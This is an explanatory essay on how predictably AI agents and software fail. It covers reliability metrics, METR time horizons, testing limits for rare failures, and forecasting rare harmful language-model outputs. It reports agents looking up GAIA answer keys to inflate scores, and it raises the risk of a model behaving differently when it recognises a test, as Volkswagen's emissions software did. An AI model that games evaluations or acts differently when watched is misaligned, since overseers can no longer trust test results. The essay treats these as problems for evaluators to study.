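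Selection can remove people who don't know how to do the job, but it can't eliminate slips, because every candidate makes them, and a test of a few hours rarely reveals a dangerous intention.

Liability and punishment also prevent some of the failures that safeguards get credit for preventing. Casinos rotate dealers partly to prevent theft, and double-entry bookkeeping makes fraud harder to hide as well as slips easier to find. The threat of dismissal can deter violations, such as a clerk skipping a tedious check, but it does much less to prevent slips and lapses, because they are unintentional. It can also turn a signalled failure into a silent one, for example if a nurse hides her own error to keep her job. Since the 1970s, American aviation has tried to avoid this by offering pilots some protection from penalties if they report their own unintentional errors.

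Liability also works when nobody foresaw the error. The patient can still be compensated, and a hospital that has to pay has a reason to look for the next error. If the mail-order firm replaces its clerk with a program, it can keep checking the invoices, but the threat of dismissal has no effect on a program, so the incentive has to fall on someone who can change it.

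## How predictably AI systems fail

Schneier and Sanders claim that language models make mistakes at seemingly random times, and with no less confidence than when they are right. Researchers can test the parts of this claim separately: whether an error recurs when the model tries the same task again, whether the model's stated confidence falls when its answer is wrong, and whether people can predict which tasks it will get wrong.

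### Running the same task five times

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It uses twelve metrics to measure four dimensions of reliability. Consistency means behaving the same way on repeated runs, robustness means coping with changed conditions, predictability means an agent's stated confidence reflects its results, and safety means failures do limited harm.

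Engineers usually define reliability more narrowly, as the probability that a system will run without failure for a given period under given conditions. Using that definition requires an operational profile, which is the mix of inputs and conditions that the system meets in use. The researchers argue that nobody can yet specify this profile for an agent that may open any web page and receive any instruction.

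The Princeton team used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where the provider allowed it, the team set the "temperature" to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words. The team then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with changed data formats, and with a 20% chance of injected faults such as a failing tool. After each attempt, the model rated its own confidence, and another language model checked for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

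Consistency of outcome has a simple formula. If an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of its runs at a task, the variance of its results is $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half. The metric subtracts the observed share of that maximum from 1:

$$C = 1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = (2p-1)^2$$

An agent that succeeds on four runs out of five has $p = 0.8$ and scores $(1.6-1)^2 = 0.36$. The score is much lower than the success rate because it is based on how often two runs agree. Two runs drawn at random from this agent agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), while two coin tosses agree 50% of the time. The formula rescales agreement so that 50% scores 0 and 100% scores 1.

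Four readers reported a mistake in the original metric. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public results page, explains that the formula used an estimate of variance that is always too large for this purpose, so any task with mixed results scored zero.

| Successes in five runs | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

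The corrected score is still slightly too high for erratic agents. Five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures, so an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. The score describes the observed runs rather than estimating what more runs would show. That choice is defensible, but it means a score from five runs isn't comparable with one from fifty.

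An agent that always fails has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. The least accurate agent on the tracker's leaderboard gets 16.7% of tasks right, but its outcome consistency is 0.80, higher than that of ten of the other fourteen. Outcome consistency across all fifteen agents ranges from 0.55 to 0.87.

### Two years of releases

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases that the study covers, but the overall reliability score, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, rose only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The final version of the study added newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and all of them were clearly more accurate than their predecessors. On GAIA, however, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The study does not include Claude Opus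 4.8 or anything later.

Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Most agents coped well with broken tools and rearranged data, but some did noticeably worse when the instruction was reworded. On the leaderboard, accuracy after rewording was 76% to 96% of what it had been with the original wording. Recent models broke far fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

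Low consistency isn't always a drawback, because a retry can fix a random failure but not one that recurs every time. It is easier to guard against an erratic agent's failures by checking its work, and against a consistent agent's by listing the tasks it fails and not assigning it those. The worst case is an erratic agent whose work goes unchecked or whose actions can't be undone.

The team also found that agents could look up GAIA's answers. The correct answer was in a file that agents could open, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went directly to websites that hosted the answer key. The final version fixes all three problems. Looking up an answer would make an agent seem more accurate and more consistent than it is, so results from before the fix deserve less weight.

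Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and each ran with only one "scaffold", the surrounding program that gives a model its tools. A review of an earlier draft on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, objected that equal weights make little sense because different failures matter to a bank and a research assistant. It also pointed out that a language model used to judge how much harm another has done must itself be shown to be reliable. The researchers accept that their metrics involve subjective choices, and they kept safety out of the average so that good scores elsewhere could not hide a rare disaster.

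### Confidence that doesn't identify the errors

Calibration means that an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. An agent should succeed on 80% of the tasks for which it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well the confidence scores rank successes above failures. An agent can have the first without the second. In an example from the Princeton study, a code-reviewing agent is about 70% confident in every bug it reports. If 70% of the reports are correct, its calibration is perfect, but a programmer can't tell from the scores which reports to ignore.

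Suppose three agents each get 700 of 1,000 tasks right, and a person has time to check 500.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Calibration score | Discrimination | Errors among the 500 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | About 150 of 300 |
| Sorting | 96% on half, 44% on the other half | 1.00 | 0.81 | 280 of 300 |
| Overconfident | 99% and 85% on the same halves | 0.78 | 0.81 | 280 of 300 |

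The second and third agents each get 480 tasks right in the half they are more confident about and 220 in the other half. Princeton's *Methodology* defines discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A discrimination of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The overconfident agent is badly calibrated but just as useful as the sorting agent for deciding what to check, because only the order of the scores matters for that. Its scores would still mislead someone who accepted everything above 80%.

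In the study, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The improvement on τ-bench is less certain than it appears from the trend, because the benchmark had only 26 usable tasks. An agent with 80% accuracy would have produced just 26 failed attempts, many of them probably on the same few tasks.

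Discrimination scores on the leaderboard range from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, which gets 80.0% of tasks right, scores 0.54.

The study's headline score for predictability combines both properties. It is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that is right 80% of the time and claims 80% confidence on every task would score $1 - 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.84$ without knowing anything about individual tasks. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard scored 0.81. The next two, at about 79% accuracy, scored 0.80, where a constant claim of 79% would have scored 0.83. All three would therefore have done better by claiming their overall accuracy as their confidence on every task. The comparison is slightly unfair because the agents did not know their overall accuracy in advance, but a firm with a few weeks of records would know it.

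These scores come from asking an agent, after it has finished, how confident it is. The PREreview reviewer notes that the wording of the question can change the answers. Another way of measuring a model's uncertainty might better distinguish successes from failures.

### Can people foresee the errors?

Two studies in 2024 found that users often couldn't identify an agent's errors when the agent couldn't do so itself. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues tested several families of models on tasks of graded difficulty, such as addition and anagrams. The models did better on average on questions that people found easy, but even the newest models had no range of easy questions on which they never erred, so users couldn't avoid errors by asking only easy questions. Later models were more likely than earlier ones to give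 a plausible wrong answer instead of avoiding a question they couldn't answer, and people checking the answers frequently missed the errors.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to the next. Someone who sees a person solve a hard physics problem, for example, will expect that person to manage an easy one. The researchers collected around 19,000 such judgments about language models across 79 kinds of task. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' successes and failures did not follow the pattern people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because they had seen it succeed and trusted it too much.

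The models in both studies are now outdated, though the people who use them have probably changed less. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run a rough test of whether newer models fail at the tasks people find hard. It records how long skilled people take to do a task, then gives the same task to AI agents. The agents do fail more often on longer tasks. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

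Someone who knew only how long those tasks take could do no better than forecast a 50% chance of success for each, with an average squared error of 0.25. Knowing which tasks belonged to which third would reduce the error to about 0.08 at most. So roughly two-thirds of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which tasks suit the model, and at most a third comes from chance. Forecasters can get some of that missing knowledge from records of past attempts, but rather little from a person's sense of what is hard.

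Task length predicts AI failure even less well across different kinds of work. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that the tasks AI can manage are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because the models' visual perception is poor. It also cites an OpenAI finding that the price clients paid for freelance programming jobs did not correlate with a model's success on them, so price would not have helped a manager decide which jobs to give the model.

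### Systematic errors and scattered ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is the same every time and how much is scatter. They borrowed a standard result from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how far its answers spread around their own average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". The split is easiest to see with three faulty pricing programs that handle the same $50 order many times:

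| Totals produced | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $54 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| $46 or $54, equally often | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| $50 or $58, equally often | 16 | 16 | 0.5 |

Averaging many runs corrects the second program's errors but does not reduce the first's. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities, and two alternative versions gave similar results.

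The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain this. The researchers therefore split the answers to each question into those that used more reasoning than usual for that question and those that used less. The answers with more reasoning were still more incoherent, though about as accurate.

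The effect of model size on coherence depended on the task. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

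Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the model has become less erratic. If bias² falls from 70 to 16 and variance falls from 30 to 24, variance's share of the error rises from 30% to 60%.

Repeating a task and combining the answers can reduce scattered errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. This is why voting worked so well on the Towers of Hanoi but does little about errors that models share. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is impractical once an agent acts in the world, since the agent usually can't return to the starting point and try again.

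Coherent errors, like repeatable failures, aren't always predictable. Scattered errors can still be more common in cases that a guard can recognise. In the experiments, accuracy was lower on questions that took more reasoning on average. A long chain of reasoning therefore gives some warning that a question is hard, and it is visible before anybody uses the answer.

The paper concludes more broadly that very capable AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. The experiments give this only limited support. Almost all the tasks had a known right answer, and the researchers believe that training had not rewarded the wrong thing in any important way on these tasks. They acknowledge that where training has rewarded the wrong thing, bias could become the main source of error as the others shrink. All the models date from 2025 or earlier,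 and the scaling results stop at 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

### Long tasks and the half-life model

METR summarises an agent's ability by its "time horizon". The 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the agent should succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the agent itself works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

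Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of the task, however far it has got. If the failure rate per minute is $h$, it completes a task of $t$ minutes with probability

$$S(t) = e^{-ht}$$

This is the chain formula $p^n$ with a very large number of very small steps, and it is also the law of radioactive decay. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. To find the longest task it completes with probability $p$, set $S(t) = p$ and solve for $t$:

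$$T_p = \frac{-\ln p}{h}$$

The unknown failure rate cancels when one horizon is divided by another:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} = \frac{-0.223}{-0.693} \approx 0.32$$

So an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time should complete 19-minute tasks 80% of the time. As a check, three 19-minute tasks take about an hour, and the agent completes all three with probability $0.8^3$, or 51%. By the same formula, the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon.

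Measured ratios are lower. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from a forum post by tdko, who collected METR's results when GPT-5 came out. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from METR (2026), a March analysis of how much the method's assumptions affect its results.

| Source of the ratio | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
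| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | A little over an hour | About 0.1 |

Ord thought 0.25 close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data. Then Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

$$S(t) = e^{-(ht)^k}$$

With $k = 1$ this is Ord's model, and with $k$ below 1 the failure rate declines as the task goes on. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord, who withdrew his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The ratio of horizons becomes $0.32^{1/k}$, which is 0.28 for $k = 0.9$ and 0.15 for $k = 0.6$. Every model in the table except Opus 4.6 falls within this range.

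METR's data can't establish whether agents become more dependable as they work through a task, though a declining failure rate seems to suggest it. METR records whether an agent passed or failed each task, and the curve compares short tasks with long ones without following the agent through any single task. Ord had already pointed out another possible explanation, which is that some tasks are easier per minute than others, so each may have a constant failure rate while the average over all of them appears to decline. GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others, which shows that tasks of similar length differ a great deal.

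The low ratio for Opus 4.6 may be partly an artefact of the S-shaped curve METR fits, which leaves almost no room for failures on very easy tasks. If a model does fail a few, the curve flattens to fit them, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours, which brought the ratio above 0.22.

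### How much the horizons can tell

METR acknowledges that these numbers are imprecise. Its January update (METR 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but only five of those times were measured, and the rest are estimates. The March analysis found that one in five estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, largely because of a handful of tasks on which it did exceptionally well. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May, it warned that the current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

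The uncertainty is greatest at the high success rates a firm would want before leaving an agent unsupervised. For a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while the Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ implies less than 40 seconds. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's curve does, because the two nearly coincide in the middle and differ only at the ends, where there are few observations. Ord calculates that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of METR's, and he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

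METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. According to its January note on limits, measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with fewer than 1% of them faulty. If errors in the test made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach 99%, and every 99% horizon would come out as zero. The current suite has about 230 tasks in total, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours.

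### The objection from capability

If accuracy keeps rising, reliability might rise with it, and perhaps none of this will matter for long. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can claim complete confidence every time.

The Princeton researchers concede that the point holds in the limit, but reply that current agents are nowhere near it. Until then, two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as Programs A and C did. The researchers also expect people to keep giving agents harder tasks as models improve, so that agents will still fail often.

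Their own leaderboard supports the objection more than they allow. The six most accurate agents also rank as the six most reliable. This is partly built into the scoring, because an agent that claims certainty about everything automatically earns a higher Brier score as it gets more answers right. But calibration has also improved, and rule-breaking has fallen. The objection does badly on discrimination, because the three most accurate agents fail less often but are not much better at signalling which attempts have failed, scoring only 0.54 to 0.66.

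In Ord's first model, raising the success rate on a task of fixed length from 50% to 99% requires the horizon to grow about 70-fold, or just over six doublings. That would take roughly four years at the seven-month doubling time he used. METR's January update puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would shorten the wait to about 18 months. A Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ would make it about two and a half years at the same 89-day doubling time. METR expects horizons at higher success rates, which nobody has measured, to follow a similar trend to the ones it can measure. If the trend holds, a firm that needs the same two-hour job done every day may be able to wait for failures to become rare.

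Another version of the objection uses human reliability as the standard instead of perfection. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online analysis of METR's data, estimates the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The trend suggests parity in 2026 or 2027, with wide uncertainty. This comparison is reasonable for choosing whom to hire for a single task, but it leaves out the checks on human workers, which organisations designed to catch familiar slips and lapses. An agent that fails equally often but in different ways would benefit less from those checks.

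The objection is therefore strongest where the task stays the same and each failure does little harm, as with the firm that could leave the improved Program C unguarded. It is weaker where people respond to each gain in capability by handing over longer tasks. METR warns in its note on limits that an agent needing half as many human interventions may not save half the labour, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

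## What testing can show about rare failures

METR estimates that it would need about 300 tasks in each band to measure a 99% horizon, which matches a general rule for showing that failures are rare. By the same rule, testing a system against the strictest safety targets would take hundreds of thousands of years, so testing alone can't show that the system meets them.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the other trials. It gets through $N$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^N$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

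$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \ln(1-p) = -2.996$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After $N$ trials without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/N$. If the mail-order firm's pricing program gets 10,000 test orders right, it may still fail on 3 orders in 10,000, because a program with that failure rate would pass the same test about one time in 20. To show that it fails on fewer than one order in a million, the firm would need the program to get 3 million test orders right in a row. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/N$, so the firm would need nearly 60% more orders to support the same claim.

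### A billion hours

The most frequently quoted target comes from civil aviation, which requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy, or about 340 years for a thousand copies running side by side.

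Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined several ways to shorten the wait. One is to extrapolate from repairs. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on under 0.1% after programmers removed its first six faults. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years.

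Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to be found first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less. In their data from one command and control system, testing for 12 times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

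Running several versions of a program and voting on their outputs doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. A certifier who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300, according to Butler and Finelli's figures.

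Testers can simulate centuries of use in days if a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at ten tests a second is no faster than using it. Computers have become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that testers can now simulate far more use than before. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the results is correct. If that program can't detect one kind of failure, even a billion passed tests are no evidence that the failure is absent.

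They also reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that no one can ever support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

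### What certifiers use instead

Certifiers therefore look at how the developers built the software as well as how it performed. The aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical limit for software errors, on the grounds that no available method gives a trustworthy figure, and call for good practice and documentation. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini summed this up as requiring a very low failure probability and then certifying it by some other, insufficient method, a description that some people called a caricature.

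Good practice is evidence, but it's hard to say how much. Suppose a company has used the same method on $n$ projects and all of them met their reliability target. An observer who began with no opinion of the method should expect the next project to succeed with probability

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

If ten out of ten products have met their targets, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will miss. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that someone checked whether the old ones succeeded.

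A mathematical proof can show that a program matches a formal description of what it should do. The description may still be wrong about the world, and people make mistakes in proofs. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

Simplicity helps because a reviewer can understand a small program completely. But in 1993 the pair thought no real application was yet small enough and well enough understood for proof to give practically complete assurance.

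Operating history provides more direct evidence. The Bell telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, and the evidence came from large numbers of switches in daily use. But this evidence is available only after customers have taken the risk of using the system.

A more reliable solution is to avoid needing such dependable software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it was built. It is feasible to demonstrate that rate by testing, which takes about 30,000 demands without failure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection. By 2011, however, the requirement for the protection system of a proposed British reactor was one failure in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than for the Sizewell B reactor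 20 years earlier.

### How prior evidence changes the bound

An assessor can combine these kinds of evidence with Bayesian statistics. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and revises it using the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer who treats every failure rate as equally likely. After $t_0$ hours without failure, this observer should believe that the system will survive another $t$ hours with probability

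$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

So 1,000 clean hours give even odds of another 1,000, and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting a million.

In the paper's most favourable example, an observer who expects even odds of a million hours without failure after the same 1,000-hour test must already have put the chance at 46% before it. The test raised that only to 50%, so nearly all the confidence came from the observer's prior belief.

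It is easy to choose a flattering prior without noticing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, guard against this by asking the assessor to state only those beliefs that the evidence supports. They then calculate the worst conclusion that is consistent with those beliefs. Suppose proofs and reviews have made an assessor 90% sure that the pricing program's failure rate is practically zero, and the assessor has no view about the other 10%. After 10,000 test orders without a failure, their formula gives the results in the second row:

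| Belief before testing | No failure in the next 10,000 orders | No failure in the next 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure rate equally likely | 50% | 9% |
| 90% sure the rate is practically zero | At least 97.4% | At least 92.7% |

The gain is large, but it is only as reliable as the 90% figure. Littlewood and Strigini think this is the right use for evidence about process and proof, since such methods aim to eliminate all faults and so bear on the "probability of perfection". The methods provide much less evidence about whether an imperfect program fails once in a million hours or once in a thousand.

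Caution can also require more testing to support a claim. For driverless cars, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example with 43 deaths in which the cautious method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives.

The whole analysis may also be mistaken. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong". Suppose a certifier is 99.9% sure that a system fails once in a billion hours, but allows a 0.1% chance that the analysis missed something and the true figure is once in 100,000. The average failure rate is then 11 times the claimed one, and almost all of it comes from that 0.1% chance. More testing of the expected kind hardly helps unless it also reduces the doubt about the analysis. This resembles Powell's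 point that nobody can rely on a design more than on its assumptions.

### Tests have to resemble use

All these calculations assume that the test cases come from the system's operational profile. If inputs of type $i$ make up a share $w_i$ of what the system receives in use, and it fails on a fraction $f_i$ of them, its overall failure rate is

$$p = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

A program's failure rate depends on its users as well as its code. Suppose a pricing program gets every Norwegian order wrong, and one order in 100,000 comes from Norway. A test of 30,000 typical orders has a 74% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, the firm concludes, correctly, that the program fails on fewer than one order in 10,000. The next year the firm advertises in Oslo, and Norwegian orders rise to a tenth of the total. The same code now fails 10,000 times as often.

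Littlewood and Strigini report that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another. In 1993 they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

The trials must also be independent. If the firm's 10,000 test orders come from 100 customers who each order the same thing every time, the test is closer to 100 trials than to 10,000, and the upper bound is about 3% instead of 0.03%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when tests may be correlated, a failure-free record can inspire less confidence than a record with a few failures. This could happen if a very long clean run suggests the tests were all alike. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence gains nothing from testing, because good results eventually make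 the assessor less confident that the system is reliable enough.

Updates cause a different problem, because test results support a claim only about the version tested, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). A repair may introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. If a firm updates its software every two weeks, each copy runs for only 336 hours per version. Showing fewer than one failure in 10,000 hours before the next update would take about 90 copies running day and night, and showing fewer than one in a billion hours would take about 9 million. In January 1990, the American long-distance telephone network, which had an excellent record, had a huge outage that engineers traced to a recent software update. Reusing software in a new setting has the same effect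 as a change of users, as happened with Ariane 5.

Finally, a system may behave differently because somebody is testing it. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have revealed this, so regulators needed measurements from ordinary driving. An AI model that can distinguish a test from real use would pose the same difficulty, even if nobody had programmed it to behave differently.

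### When somebody is looking for the failure

The rule of three describes inputs that arrive without regard to whether they cause a failure. An adversary chooses them because they do.

Suppose one input in a million makes a program approve a payment that it should refuse. An ordinary customer will almost certainly never send that input. Someone who can try random inputs and see the results will find it after about a million attempts on average, which takes about 28 hours at ten attempts a second. A search guided by knowledge of the program may be much quicker. If the failure is repeatable, the finder can then trigger it every time, and so can anyone they share the input with.

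Testing a random sample therefore does not measure the risk from an adversary, who needs only one failing input. If a program accepts a trillion different inputs and passes a million random tests, the rule of three allows up to 3 million failing inputs. The risk depends on whether a failing input exists, how hard it is to find, and how much harm it does before somebody notices.

Random failures have this problem too, because an adversary can repeat a request until the program fails, just as an honest user can repeat it until the program succeeds. If a program has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time it receives a particular request, someone who sends the request a million times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure.

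When failures are predictable, the inputs that cause them can be listed and a guard can block them. But the list is equally useful to an attacker if nobody has installed the guard. Keeping it secret helps only until someone finds the same inputs by searching.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Companies usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular one answers billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use small tests to forecast failures at that larger scale.

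They exploit a property that conventional software usually lacks. A deterministic program either fails on an input or doesn't, so a clean test contains no near misses. A language model can give many different answers to the same query. A query that produces a harmful answer one time in 10,000 will look safe after a single try, but repeated sampling can reveal the difference. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. The method works as follows:

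1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find $S(\psi)$, the share of test queries that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, to those ten points. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives reasons to expect a line of this kind far out in the tail.
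5. To forecast the riskiest of $n$ queries, extend the line to the point where the share is $1/n$, and convert that score back into a probability.

On such a line, $-\ln p$ shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen from six to four, so it should keep falling by a third at each step:

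| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (observed) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

A company that tested 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the extremes did so 72% of the time.

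The forecasts missed by a factor of about 50 on average, much more than these percentages suggest, so some must have been wrong by several orders of magnitude. Most of the large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute gap between forecast and truth was under 0.02.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would produce such an answer more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, though its answers may not reflect what it would do.

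Risk can also build up across many queries that are each very unlikely to cause harm. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 test queries, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

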